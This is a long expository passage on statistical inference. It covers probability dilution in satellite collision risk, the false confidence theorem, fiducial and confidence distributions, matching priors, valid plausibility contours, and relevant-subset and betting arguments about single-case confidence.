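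The threshold makes more sense as a judgement about relative losses. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, show that minimising expected loss means manoeuvring when the probability of collision exceeds a ratio of losses. A threshold of 0.0001 implies that a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre.

That reasoning works only if the probabilities match actual frequencies. Hejduk and colleagues compare a diluted encounter to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park, which are unlikely to be next to each other. This is right if the cars' positions are effectively random. Similarly, if the true miss positions over thousands of encounters are spread evenly across the plane, the flat prior describes them correctly and the posterior is calibrated on average. Few diluted encounters would then end in a collision, so ignoring them would be a defensible policy,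 although it would give no protection in the rare encounter that is a direct hit.

Nobody has established that the collision probabilities match frequencies. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up collision probabilities may not give the long-run number of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption. Two of them also wrote the 2019 defence.

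Hejduk and colleagues also argue from the amount of untracked debris. They cite an estimate that about 500,000 objects in orbit are at least one centimetre across, large enough to destroy most satellites. The catalogue contains about 22,000 of these. Operators already accept the risk from the other 95%, so they see no reason to treat ambiguous encounters with catalogued objects differently. This argument shows that such encounters may add little to a satellite's total risk. It is a weaker reason for ignoring them, because operators can do nothing about untracked objects but can often get better data on tracked ones.

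Hejduk and Snow suggest comparing rules in a way that accounts for missed collisions. They use a method by Sweetser and colleagues to compute how often a rule would detect a direct hit, the quantity shown in the table of detection rates. If a satellite has a lifetime collision risk of 0.0004 from trackable objects and a rule detects 90% of collisions, the remaining risk is 0.00004. Operators can weigh that reduction against the number of manoeuvres the rule requires.

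### Testing the miss distance

Elkantassi and Davison argue that the collision probability is the wrong quantity to estimate. Once the true paths are fixed, the probability of a collision is either 0 or 1, and the computed number is an estimate of it. On this view, dilution is not a paradox, because an estimate changes with the quality of the data. They prefer to estimate the miss distance. Their method tests the hypothesis that the distance equals a safety limit, with a greater distance as the alternative, and recommends considering action unless the p-value is very small. When the data are poor, the test cannot reject the dangerous hypothesis, so the method leads to caution.

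One of their examples is the February 2009 collision between Iridium 33, a working US communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian one. With a predicted miss distance of 698 metres and a limit of 20 metres, the collision probability is 0.0000115, well below 0.0001. The p-value is 0.0012, or 0.0072 with a more accurate approximation, so the test would have triggered action. This is limited evidence for the test. The formula above gives their collision probability when the tracking error is 200 metres, and at that error a three-standard-deviation ellipse would have failed to flag the collision too. A single collision, chosen because it happened, also can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

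Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, compared the collision probability with the p-value on about 76,000 real encounters from NASA, using predictions from about 12 hours before closest approach. They prove that the collision probability never exceeds the p-value. The proof resembles the one for convex assertions. The p-value is the probability of a half-plane that contains the whole disc and touches it at the point closest to the estimate, measured in standard errors.

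At a threshold of 0.0001, the p-value flagged 11,576 encounters and the collision probability flagged 315. With its threshold raised to 0.1, the p-value still flagged 5,246 encounters, but no longer flagged 79 of the 315 that the collision probability had flagged. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so these counts show how often the methods disagree but not which one is right.

The p-value in this comparison is also only approximately calibrated, and the approximation is worst when dilution is strongest. If the tracking error is much larger than the satellites, a direct hit gets a p-value below 0.0001 in 0.1% of cases, ten times the nominal rate. The p-value falls below 0.1 in 44% of cases, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss nearly half of direct hits. Elkantassi and Davison's more accurate version reduces this miscalibration. In one of their simulations with large errors, an error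 rate that should have been 0.5% was 0.78% with the ordinary approximation and 0.58% with the improved one.

### How far the case generalises

In the satellite problem, false confidence affects the assertion operators most want to rely on, that the satellites will miss, and it does so at ordinary levels of tracking error. This counters the objection that false confidence affects only assertions nobody cares about. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept this diagnosis but propose a different solution, a probability distribution designed for the miss distance alone.

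The case cannot show how common such assertions are. Balch and colleagues studied it because a satellite navigator had already brought the problem to Balch's attention. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) acknowledged in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, their reply to Cunen and colleagues, that researchers had constructed only a few affected assertions, in specific examples.

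Balch and colleagues expect severe cases where failure corresponds to a bounded set of parameter values, as a collision does. In many engineering questions, the failure set is not bounded. For example, "the load exceeds the beam's strength" is a one-sided assertion about a difference, and such assertions are safe in many standard models.

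## Probability distributions designed for correct interval coverage

Cunen and colleagues proposed a probability distribution for the miss distance that would have correct error rates. Statisticians have tried to build such distributions since 1930. The false confidence theorem implies that none of them can be calibrated for every assertion about a continuous parameter. They differ in which assertions they are calibrated for, and in whether that calibration is exact or holds only in large samples.

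### Fisher's fiducial argument

Fisher's first example was the correlation ρ between two normally distributed quantities. Let F(r; ρ) be the probability of a sample correlation of r or less when the true correlation is ρ. The argument, as Dawid (2020) sets it out in *Fiducial inference then and now*, has three steps:

1. Over repeated samples, F(R; ρ) at the true ρ is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. After seeing the value r, Fisher keeps the uniform distribution, although r is now fixed and ρ is the quantity that varies.
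3. F(r; ρ) falls as ρ rises, so ρ is at most c exactly when F(r; ρ) is at least F(r; c). This has probability 1 − F(r; c).

The result is the fiducial probability of "ρ is at most c". If ρ is above c, then F(R; c) is at least F(R; ρ), which is uniform. The false assertion therefore gets a probability of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of samples. The same reasoning applies to "ρ is above c", and both guarantees are exact.

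For a sample of four pairs with a correlation of 0.99, Fisher calculated a 5% fiducial probability that the true correlation ρ is below 0.765. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, shows that Fisher at first meant this as a statement about coverage, that is, in 5% of all samples, ρ lies below the limit calculated from the sample. Fisher noted that if the populations were drawn at random from a known prior, ρ might be below 0.765 in 10% of the samples with a correlation of exactly 0.99, and he saw no contradiction between the two figures. He later abandoned this reading and treated fiducial probability as a statement about the particular sample observed.

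A fiducial distribution looks like a posterior, and in 1958 Lindley determined when it is one. There must be a way to transform the data and the parameter so that the parameter simply shifts the data, as the temperature shifts the thermometer's reading. The fiducial distribution is then the posterior from a flat prior on the transformed parameter. In other models no prior produces it, and fiducial calculations can contradict each other. Suppose observations have density θ²(x + 1)e^(−θx)/(θ + 1). An analyst who uses the fiducial distribution from an observation x as the prior for a further observation y gets a density for θ proportional to

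> θ³ e^(−θ(x + y)) [1 + (1 + θ)(1 + x)] / (1 + θ)³.

Reversing the order of the observations replaces x with y inside the square brackets, so the conclusion depends on which observation came first.

Lindley's result counts against treating fiducial probabilities as ordinary probabilities that Bayes's rule can update, but the one-sided limits still have exact error rates. Fraser drew the opposite lesson, that Bayesian statements are the ones that fail to be true at the stated rate when the model cannot be transformed into a location model.

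The fiducial argument sometimes keeps its coverage when there are several parameters. For a normal sample with unknown mean and variance, it gives a joint distribution whose one-sided limits for the mean are those of Student's t and whose limits for the variance are also exact. But *Fiducial theory and optimal inference* (2013) reports simulations in which the coverage is not exact for the difference between the means of two normal samples with different unknown variances (the Behrens–Fisher problem). It was still an open question whether the coverage is at least conservative.

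### Stein's squared length

Charles Stein showed how badly coverage can fail in *An Example of Wide Discrepancy Between Fiducial and Confidence Intervals* (1959). Suppose we have n independent readings, each normal with variance 1 and its own unknown mean, and we want to know ψ, the sum of the squared means. Let T be the sum of the squared readings.

Over repeated samples, T has mean ψ + n and variance 2n + 4ψ, because each error adds 1 to the sum on average. The joint fiducial distribution treats each mean as normal around its reading, which adds errors a second time. Given T, ψ then has mean T + n and variance 2n + 4T. This distribution is therefore centred near ψ + 2n, but its standard deviation grows only like the square root of n when ψ is of the same order as n. With many means, almost all of the distribution lies above the true value of ψ.

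The table shows how often the fiducial 95% lower limit is below the true squared length, which should happen in 95% of samples.

| Number of means | True squared length | Coverage of the 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 87% |
| 10 | 10 | 13% |
| 50 | 50 | below 0.001% |

A fiducial distribution that is safe for one-sided assertions about each mean is not safe for one-sided assertions about a non-linear combination ψ of the means, such as "ψ is above c".

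Working from the distribution of T itself removes the problem. If ten readings give a T of 20, the fiducial lower limit is 15.3. The correct lower limit is 0.95, the value of ψ for which T would be 20 or more in 5% of samples. *A geometric formulation of fiducial probability* (2012) attributes the discrepancy to Stein's choice of fiducial distribution and cites his remark that a more reasonable one leads to confidence intervals. This corrects the limit for ψ but gives up the idea of using one joint distribution for every question. *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example* (Plante, 1984) adds that when n is large, the same set can lie within the regions of two procedures, one with coverage close to 0 and the other with coverage close to 1, so coverage is a property of the procedure and cannot be determined from the set alone.

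### Matching priors

A Bayesian can approach the same goal by choosing a prior based on the error rates it produces. *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods* (Welch and Peers, 1963) starts from Lindley's question of when Bayesian and confidence limits agree, and works out what happens in large samples when they don't agree exactly.

Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with unknown mean μ. With a flat prior on μ, the 95% lower limit covers the true mean in 91.0% of samples of ten and 93.9% of samples of a hundred. With a prior proportional to 1/μ, which is the Jeffreys prior for this model, coverage is exact for every sample size because taking logarithms turns μ into a shift. In other smooth models with one parameter, coverage under the Jeffreys prior is usually only approximate, but the error in one-sided coverage shrinks like 1/n,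 compared with 1/√n for most priors.

Exact matching extends to models with several parameters if shifting, rescaling or similarly transforming the data corresponds to transforming the parameter. *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) credits Fraser with the result that in these models the fiducial distribution is the posterior from a particular prior, the right Haar prior. Regions for the whole parameter that contain the fiducial distribution's highest densities relative to that prior have exact coverage. One model can have several such families of transformations, which can lead to different priors and different fiducial distributions.

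None of this solves Stein's problem, where the flat prior is the right Haar prior. In ten dimensions, a flat prior gives lengths near 2 about 500 times as much weight as lengths near 1, because the shell of points at distance r from the origin has a volume proportional to r⁹. Dividing the prior by r⁹ removes this preference, which suits questions about the length. But the new prior favors points close to the origin, so it is a poor choice for questions about a single mean. Hjort and Schweder (2017), in *Confidence distributions and related themes*, note that objective Bayesians accept this and tailor the prior to the parameter of interest. An analyst with ten questions may then need ten priors, and the ten posteriors will not form one joint distribution. Martin suggests that if one default prior worked for every question, somebody would have found it by now. The false confidence theorem is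 a better argument, because it shows that no such prior exists for a continuous parameter.

### Generalised fiducial inference

After decades of neglect, the fiducial argument has been the subject of renewed interest since the mid-2000s. The most developed modern version is Jan Hannig's generalised fiducial inference, which also works for models that Fisher's argument can't handle. Like Dempster's method, it starts from an equation X = a(θ, U). It then does the following:

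1. Draw a fresh U and find the θ for which a(θ, U) comes closest to the observed data.
2. Keep that θ only if the remaining distance is at most ε.
3. Repeat, and let ε shrink to zero.

Under suitable conditions, the values of θ that survive have a density proportional to L(θ) J(x, θ), where L is the likelihood. The factor J measures how fast the generated data move as θ changes. For exponential waiting times, it is proportional to 1/μ, so the result is the posterior from the matching prior. For normal data whose variance equals their mean θ, it is proportional to

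> √(Σ(xᵢ + θ)²) / θ.

This depends on the data, which a prior cannot do. It also depends on how one measures distance, and on the choice of equation.

When the model has the transformation structure described above, the method gives the same distribution as the right Haar prior, with the same exact regions. For other models, its guarantee holds only in large samples, meaning many observations for a fixed number of parameters. As Martin explains, the distribution then approaches a normal one centred on the best-fitting parameter value, so its confidence limits are approximately correct. In Stein's problem, where each mean has one reading, J is constant and the method reproduces the fiducial distribution that Stein criticised.

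### Confidence distributions

A confidence distribution is defined by its coverage property. For a parameter ψ with true value ψ₀, it is a distribution function C(ψ, x), calculated from the data x, such that C(ψ₀, X) is uniform over repeated samples. Min-ge Xie and Kesar Singh reviewed the approach in 2013, and Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort wrote a book on it in 2016. *Safe Probability* (2016) describes confidence distributions as largely the same as fiducial distributions, with the stipulation that they be used only for certain inferences related to confidence. In the thermometer example, the confidence distribution is the flat-prior posterior.

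The usual way to construct a confidence distribution is to find a function of the data and ψ whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameters. In Stein's problem, the probability that T is at least as large as its observed value, as a function of ψ, is an exact confidence distribution. When no such function is available, a likelihood ratio with a chi-square approximation gives a confidence distribution that is correct in large samples.

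Hjort and Schweder give an example of each kind. The first uses six trials of the drug lidocaine in heart attack patients. The confidence distribution for the relative risk of death, which is exact apart from a correction for counts, is centred at 1.73 with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 3.03. The confidence that the drug does not increase the risk is 0.021. The second concerns Usain Bolt's first 100-metre world record, 9.72 seconds in May 2008. From the fast races of 2000 to 2007, they estimate a probability of 0.034, as of 1 January 2008, that somebody would run that time or better that year. The 90% interval, which relies on the large-sample approximation, runs from 0 to 0.189.

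A confidence distribution can also place probability on a boundary. The economist Christopher Sims used a flat prior for a parameter that could not be negative. Because the unrestricted best estimate was negative, the confidence distribution puts 0.90 of its probability on exactly zero, whereas Sims's posterior puts all its probability on positive values.

Christian Robert (2012), a Bayesian, objects in *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* that confidence distributions merely restate confidence intervals, and that a parameter has as many confidence distributions as there are ways of constructing intervals. If a confidence distribution matches a posterior, Robert would rather choose the prior openly, and if it matches none, he considers it incoherent as probability. Hjort and Schweder concede that a confidence distribution represents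 a family of intervals, but say the novelty is in using it as a summary on a par with a posterior.

Coverage is also a poor measure of an interval's quality. Tong Zhang, in *Discussion of the paper "Is Bayes posterior just quick and dirty confidence"*, points out that a method that ignores the data and returns the whole parameter range 95% of the time, and nothing otherwise, has exact 95% coverage. Zhang then gives a less artificial case in which θ is either 0 or 1 and the readings have different standard deviations under the two values. If these are 10 under θ = 0 and 0.1 under θ = 1, a reading of 1.1 is about 60 times as probable under θ = 1. The 95% region from the confidence distribution still includes 0, because 1.1 is a typical reading when the standard deviation is 10. Zhang constructs regions with the same coverage that never include both values. The contour that ranks values by likelihood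 has the same advantage, because it compares each value with the alternatives. After a reading of 1.1, it gives 0 a plausibility of only 0.008.

### The exchange over the miss distance

Cunen and colleagues disagreed with Balch and colleagues, who proved the false confidence theorem, about which assertions a confidence distribution protects from false confidence. In their 2020 comment, Cunen and colleagues used the two-dimensional satellite problem, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ in each direction. A collision means that the distance is below 2.00, and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites barely collide. For each of several values of σ, they simulated 100,000 pairs of readings and computed the probability of no collision from both the flat-prior posterior for the position and a confidence distribution for the distance alone.

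The confidence distribution gave "no collision" a value above 0.95 in only 5% of the simulated data sets, whatever the noise level. For the posterior, this rate rose with the noise. By direct calculation, it is 17% when σ is 2 and 100% once σ passes about 6.2, because beyond that point the posterior probability of no collision cannot fall below 0.95. The comment's abstract describes confidence distributions as free of false confidence, but its main text limits the claim to interval statements.

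Martin and colleagues replied in 2021 that the theorem applies to every probability distribution for a continuous parameter, including this one. In their simulations, with a true distance of 2 and σ equal to 1, 2 and 4, the same confidence distribution tended to assign high confidence to the false assertion that the distance is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. An exact calculation shows that this confidence never falls below 0.64, 0.86 and 0.96 at the three noise levels, whatever the readings. At the highest noise level, the false assertion therefore gets confidence above 0.95 in every data set, although validity permits this in at most 5% of data sets.

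Both results follow from the definition. Suppose the true distance is δ₀, so that C(δ₀) is uniform.

- If a false assertion lies entirely below δ₀, its confidence is at most C(δ₀).
- If it lies entirely above δ₀, its confidence is at most 1 − C(δ₀).

Both bounds are uniform, so assertions of these kinds are calibrated, including every false one-sided assertion and every false interval, since an interval that misses the truth must lie on one side of it. Martin and colleagues are therefore too broad when they list two-sided intervals among the assertions at risk. Calibration can fail for false assertions with a part on each side of the truth, such as the complement of an interval, because the confidence distribution adds the probabilities of the two parts.

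Cunen and colleagues are therefore right about the navigator's question, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge. But someone who treats the confidence distribution as an ordinary distribution and uses it to answer other questions loses the guarantee. Schweder and Hjort had warned that distributions derived from a confidence distribution by ordinary calculation need not be confidence distributions.

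Martin and colleagues propose a repair that uses the confidence curve, |2C(d) − 1|, which confidence distribution users already draw. One minus this curve is a plausibility contour,

> pl(d) = 1 − |2C(d) − 1|.

At the true distance, C is uniform, so the contour is also uniform and therefore strongly valid. The consonant beliefs it gives are calibrated for all assertions. In the simulation, high belief in "at most 1.5 or at least 2.5" no longer occurred too often.

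The table compares the three methods on a data set from the 2020 comment, with an observed distance of 5.00 and σ = 2.50.

| Assertion | Flat-prior posterior | Confidence distribution | Consonant belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above 2 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Distance at most 1.5 or at least 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The consonant belief for the one-sided assertion is lower than the confidence distribution's value, which was already calibrated. An analyst who only wants to know about a collision therefore gets a lower belief value without benefiting from the wider guarantee.

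The formula also needs an adjustment that the reply omits. Because a distance cannot be negative, the confidence distribution assigns probability exp(−D²/2σ²) to exactly zero, where D is the observed distance. If this probability exceeds one half, the contour never reaches 1, and the formula would give positive belief to an impossible assertion. Dividing the contour by its highest value, as in Cella's fusion method, fixes this without harming calibration.

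### Balch's confidence box

Replacing a single probability distribution with a non-additive belief assignment does not guarantee calibration. For counts, the pair of Clopper–Pearson limits defines such an assignment, which Michael Balch calls a confidence box. According to Martin and colleagues, Balch showed in 2020 that the confidence box for a binomial success rate also suffers from false confidence.

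The coin example shows why. The box gives belief to "θ is not 0.5" when the lower limit is above 0.5 or the upper limit is below it. These events cannot happen together, so the belief is the sum of their probabilities and depends only on the two limits. Dempster's method has the same limits, so the box fails on the fair coin in the same way. The beliefs in the one-sided assertions are calibrated, and the failure again comes from adding them.

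Martin and colleagues conclude that coverage together with consonance is what removes false confidence, and credit Denœux and Li with the proof.

### Turning a valid contour into a probability distribution

Statisticians are used to probability distributions, and Martin does not expect them to switch to contours soon. In *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, Martin (2025) therefore starts from a valid contour and looks for the probability distribution that best represents it. A distribution is compatible with a contour if it never gives an assertion more probability than the assertion's plausibility. Equivalently, it gives every 1 − α region of the contour a probability of at least 1 − α. The best approximation gives each region exactly 1 − α, so it is no more precise than necessary. Martin's method for computing contours, which samples points from the boundaries of these regions, produces such a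 distribution.

In models with the transformation structure, Martin proves that the posterior from the right Haar prior is such an approximation. Fisher's and the default Bayesian distributions have good coverage in those models because they are probability summaries of a valid contour. In smooth models generally, spreading the points evenly over each boundary gives a distribution that approaches the same normal limit as other default posteriors.

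The construction fixes the probability of each region but not how the remaining probability is split between the two ends, and one-sided assertions depend on that split. Suppose seven exponential waiting times add up to 14, so the best-fitting mean is 2. Martin's recommended version splits the remaining probability equally, with 5% below the 90% region and 5% above it. Over repeated samples, the true mean lies below the region in 3.7% of cases and above it in 6.3%, so the region has exact coverage but the one-sided limits do not. The posterior from the 1/μ prior has the same 90% region and puts the correct 3.7% below it and 6.3% above. Martin is inclined to prefer the Bayesian version where one exists, though his reason is that it is easier to compute.

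In harder models, the approximation is difficult to find. *Computationally efficient variational-like approximations of possibilistic inferential models* (2024) chooses the member of a simple family of distributions that best matches the required probabilities, much as variational Bayes replaces a complicated posterior with a simpler distribution. The accuracy of the coverage then depends on how close the match is.

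Even a perfect approximation is not calibrated for every assertion, because it is additive. In the satellite problem, the approximation to the valid contour for the relative position is the flat-prior posterior, which causes probability dilution.

Martin's remedy is to derive a valid contour for the quantity of interest first, and only then approximate it by a distribution. For the miss distance, this leads back to something like the confidence distribution of Cunen and colleagues, which is safe for one-sided questions about the distance but must be replaced for questions about anything else. Martin proves that a single joint approximation can work for some features, including linear ones, but only if one builds it with that feature in mind.

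Sometimes no probability distribution can match the plausibility regions exactly. For example, when the parameter is the ratio of two noisy means, every possible value can have a plausibility of at least 0.2. The 95% region is then the whole line, and any probability distribution must give it a probability of 1 instead of 0.95.

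## Whether repeated-sampling guarantees justify confidence in a single result

Interval coverage, validity and strong validity all describe how a method performs over many samples. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about whether someone with only one sample can use these guarantees to judge how much confidence to place in the result.

### Neyman's refusal and Schweder's answer

When Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1937, he denied that the 95% applies to any single interval. Once the thermometer shows 1, the interval from −0.96 to 2.96 either contains the temperature or does not, so the probability that it does is either 1 or 0. Likewise, the thousandth digit of π is a fixed number even to someone who has not calculated it. Neyman did not consider this a defect. In *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics* (1977), he describes the aim as deducing rules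 for adjusting our actions to the observations so that the actions succeed as often as possible. A rule that is right 95% of the time can be worth following even if we hold no belief about the current case.

Schweder and Hjort take the opposite view, that confidence is epistemic probability. *Resolving the induction problem* (2020) describes their position as a Neyman-style interpretation of the logical probability Fisher was looking for. In *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) broadly agree but find it unclear what kind of probability this is, since the only widely accepted epistemic probability is Bayesian and Schweder and Hjort's is not. They look for a test of when a coverage rate applies to the observed interval, and begin with a case where it clearly does not.

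### An interval that is right seven times in nine

Let θ be an unknown whole number, and take two independent draws, each equally likely to be θ−1, θ or θ+1. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger misses θ only if both draws are θ−1 or both are θ+1, which happens in two of the nine equally likely pairs. Its coverage is therefore 7/9, whatever θ is.

If someone draws 3 and 5, θ must be 4, because no other value could produce both numbers. If they draw 3 and 3, θ could be 2, 3 or 4. The interval then contains only the value 3, and intervals from two equal draws contain θ one time in three.

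| The two draws | How often this happens | Interval contains θ | Likelihood-ranked belief that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ by 2 | 2/9 | always | 1 |
| Differ by 1 | 4/9 | always | 1 |
| Agree | 3/9 | 1/3 of the time | 0 |

The last column comes from the contour that ranks parameter values by relative likelihood. After observing 3 and 5, every value except 4 has likelihood and plausibility 0, so "θ equals 4" has belief 1. After observing 3 and 3, the values 2, 3 and 4 fit equally well and each has plausibility 1, so "θ equals 3" has belief 0. This is more cautious than a price of 1/3, but the plausibility of 1 means that the interval could still be right.

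### Relevant subsets

Fisher argued in 1956 that a probability applies to a single case only if we cannot recognise a subset, containing that case, in which the probability is different. Zabell recounts that Fisher thought this idea finally justified the step from a probability about data to one about a parameter, but the argument relied on yet another intuition.

Robert Buehler turned the idea into a betting game in 1959. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, retells it with two players. Peter announces intervals with coverage γ and accepts bets at matching odds, such as 19 to 1 for 95%. Paula sees the same data, knows no more than Peter about θ, and decides each time whether to bet. Let C be the class of data sets in which she bets against him. She is sure to profit in the long run if, for some fixed c above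 zero,

> Pθ{interval contains θ, given that the data fall in C} ≤ γ − c, for every θ.

C is then a negatively biased relevant subset. If the coverage within C is instead at least γ + c for every θ, C is positively biased and Paula bets on the interval. Buehler calls C semi-relevant if the coverage is on the same side of γ for every θ but may come arbitrarily close to γ. In the example with two draws, the pairs that agree form a negatively biased relevant subset, and the pairs that differ form a positively biased one.

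Cousins's own example comes from particle physics, where a quantity such as a mass cannot be negative but its measurement x can be. With normal errors of variance 1, the classical 95% upper limit is x + 1.64. If x is below −1.64, the limit is negative and therefore wrong, so Paula wins every bet against it. She also profits if she bets whenever x is below 0, because the limit is then right at most 90% of the time, or whenever x is below 0.7, because it is then right at most 93.4% of the time.

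The class of readings below 0 is relevant, rather than only semi-relevant, because the mass cannot be negative. If the mass could take any value, the upper limit would still be right less than 95% of the time among these readings, but the shortfall would approach zero for very negative masses, since nearly all readings would then be below 0.

One patch is to report the single value 0 whenever the limit is negative. The interval then always contains a true value of 0, so Paula can no longer be sure of winning, and the method is no longer faulty under Buehler's definition. But if the true mass is 0.1, every limit based on a reading below −1.64 is still wrong. Cousins says that the patch evades the definition without curing the problem. He prefers the intervals he introduced with Gary Feldman, which rank parameter values by relative likelihood and are the regions of the likelihood-ranked contour.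 After a reading of −2, the 95% region runs from 0 to 0.62 instead of being empty.

David Wallace, also in 1959, found a condition under which no semi-relevant subsets exist. Suppose that some proper prior, one with a finite total weight, gives every interval in the procedure posterior probability γ. The argument takes two steps:

1. Draw θ from that prior and then draw the data. Among the cases that fall in any class C, the interval is right in a fraction γ, because it has posterior probability γ after every data set in C.
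2. That fraction is also an average, over θ, of the coverage within C. If the coverage were below γ for every θ, the average would be below γ too, which contradicts step 1. The same reasoning excludes coverage above γ for every θ.

Flat priors are not proper, so this does not cover most standard intervals. According to Cousins, statisticians after Buehler found semi-relevant subsets so common that they required only that a procedure have no negatively biased relevant subsets.

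Classes of data sets that meet Buehler's condition can be hard to find. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) studies intervals from correlated measurements and classifies data sets by how strongly the measurements disagree. Selecting only the data sets with the highest disagreement, or only those with the lowest, does not meet the condition for every true value. A class that combines both extremes can meet it, at least in an approximate calculation, but few analysts would think to check such a class.

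### The betting-market argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person accepts and that together lose money whatever happens. Prices that obey the laws of probability rule out a Dutch book. This is a weak test of the number 7/9, because after draws of 3 and 3, someone who prices "the interval is right" at 7/9 and "the interval is wrong" at 2/9 passes it. In Buehler's game that person loses over many repetitions but may win a single bet.

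Pawitan and colleagues strengthen the test by adding a market of traders who all know the model and the data. If the market price of the ticket is 1/3 after draws of 3 and 3, an opponent can buy it at that price, sell it to the person who quotes 7/9, and keep 4/9 whatever θ is. After draws of 3 and 5, the opponent buys from that person at 7/9, sells to the market at 1, and keeps 2/9. They call a confidence level epistemic if nobody can exploit it this way, which requires that the data contain no relevant subset.

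Their theorem says when that holds. It starts from a number T calculated from the data, and from the confidence density based on T. Dividing this density by the likelihood of T gives what they call the implied prior, which may depend on the data. The conditions are as follows:

1. T varies continuously, and each of its quantiles rises strictly with θ.
2. The implied prior is positive and has finite total weight on every bounded range.
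3. The logarithm of the implied prior is uniformly continuous in the data, so that small changes in the data change it only slightly, everywhere.
4. The interval's endpoints stay bounded as long as the data do.

Multiplying the implied prior by the likelihood of the whole data set and rescaling the product gives a density. Intervals that always contain a share γ of this density have no relevant subsets in either direction. Their coverage is γ if T is sufficient, meaning that it captures all the information in the data about θ, but otherwise it may differ from γ. The thermometer reading meets all the conditions, so its 95% interval deserves 95% confidence in this sense.

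If T is not sufficient, the remedy is to condition on an ancillary, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ. In the example with two draws, the distance between the draws is ancillary, and the confidence levels given that distance are 1 and 1/3. The theorem assumes continuous data, so it does not strictly apply here, but the case where the draws agree is easy to check directly. For any set of values the draws might share, the interval contains θ at least a third of the time if θ is in the set, and never if θ is just outside it. The bias therefore cannot have the same sign for every θ, so no further relevant subset exists.

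The theorem also does not cover Student's t-interval for a normal mean, because it places no limit on the unknown variance. Pawitan and colleagues cite proofs from the 1960s that this interval has relevant subsets. With two observations, the 50% t-interval runs from the smaller to the larger. Among samples whose absolute sum is at most 1.5 times their absolute difference, this interval contains the mean more than 60% of the time, whatever the mean and variance are. Among the other samples, it contains the mean less than 50% of the time, though the shortfall approaches zero as the mean becomes large compared with the standard deviation.

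The argument shows that 7/9 is a bad price for someone who has seen the draws, but it is less convincing as a proof that 1/3 is the right price. For a fixed θ, the objective chance that θ equals 3 is 0 or 1, as Neyman insisted. Traders therefore arrive at 1/3 only if they already accept the conditional coverage rate as the price of a single case, which is the disputed step. Traders who knew that θ was even would price the ticket at 0. Pawitan and colleagues assume that traders have no such knowledge, and they concede that the market may have no settled price if there are several ways to choose the ancillary.

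Epistemic confidence also does not prevent false confidence, because the thermometer's flat-prior density passes the test. The theorem is about intervals that move with the reading and always contain the same share of the density, but the share in a fixed assertion changes with the reading.

### Validity is an average too

Validity is defined for a fixed assertion, but like confidence, it averages over samples. In the example with two draws, suppose a contour gives plausibility 1 to every value from the smaller draw to the larger, and 2/9 to every other whole number. The true θ then has plausibility 2/9 in exactly 2/9 of samples, so this contour is strongly valid. It also gives the interval a belief of 7/9 after every pair of draws, though the belief should be much lower after 3 and 3, and should be 1 after 3 and 5. Strong validity alone therefore does not avoid the objection to confidence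 intervals.

Ranking by likelihood helps, as the table above shows, and it handles an example that David Cox gave in 1958. A fair coin flip decides which of two instruments takes a measurement, and the analyst knows which one was used. Suppose the instruments have standard deviations of 1 and 10. Reporting x ± 16.45 regardless of the instrument gives 95% coverage overall, but 100% with the more precise instrument and 90% with the less precise one. The likelihood-ranked contour gives x ± 1.96 for the first and x ± 19.6 for the second, so coverage is 95% with either instrument.

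This contour fails if the example changes slightly. Suppose the first instrument still has normal errors with variance 1, but the second has errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With the second instrument, every value within 0.5 of the reading has the same likelihood, so the true value always has a relative likelihood of 1. The contour for a reading from the first instrument is based on how often either instrument would produce a fit this poor. The second never would, so each plausibility is half what it would be if the analyst had considered the first instrument alone. The 95% region therefore shrinks to x ± 1.64, which is right 90% of the time with the first instrument. The contour is still strongly valid, because coverage is 100% with the second instrument and 95% overall, but anyone with a reading from the first instrument knows that the region's true error rate is 10%.

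The cure is to calculate the contour's probability with the instrument held fixed. The guarantee then applies within each recognisable class,

> Pθ{pl(θ) ≤ α, given the instrument used} ≤ α, for every θ and every α,

and averaging over instruments gives back ordinary strong validity. An analyst cannot extend this indefinitely, however. Conditioning on the whole data set leaves nothing random, and the interval is then simply right or wrong. John Venn described the general difficulty in the nineteenth century: any case belongs to many classes, with different frequencies in each. Ancillaries are a reasonable place to stop, because learning one says nothing about θ by itself, but some models have several competing ancillaries and others have no useful one.

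### Avoiding sure loss

Bayesians usually ask whether a person's degrees of belief are coherent as betting prices, which concerns one data set at a time. For a belief function, belief is the most the analyst would pay for a ticket on an assertion, and plausibility is the least the analyst would sell one for. After a reading of 1, an analyst using the consonant belief function would pay up to 0.683 for a ticket on "θ is above 0" and would sell one only for 1. Between these prices the analyst declines to trade. The classical Dutch book argument for ordinary probability assumes that people will buy and sell at the same price. Martin points out that without this assumption, avoiding a sure loss no longer requires additivity.

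A valid contour avoids sure loss because some probability distribution lies between its beliefs and plausibilities. Such a distribution exists whenever the contour reaches 1. An analyst who bets according to the contour accepts only bets that are also acceptable at that distribution's prices, and no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

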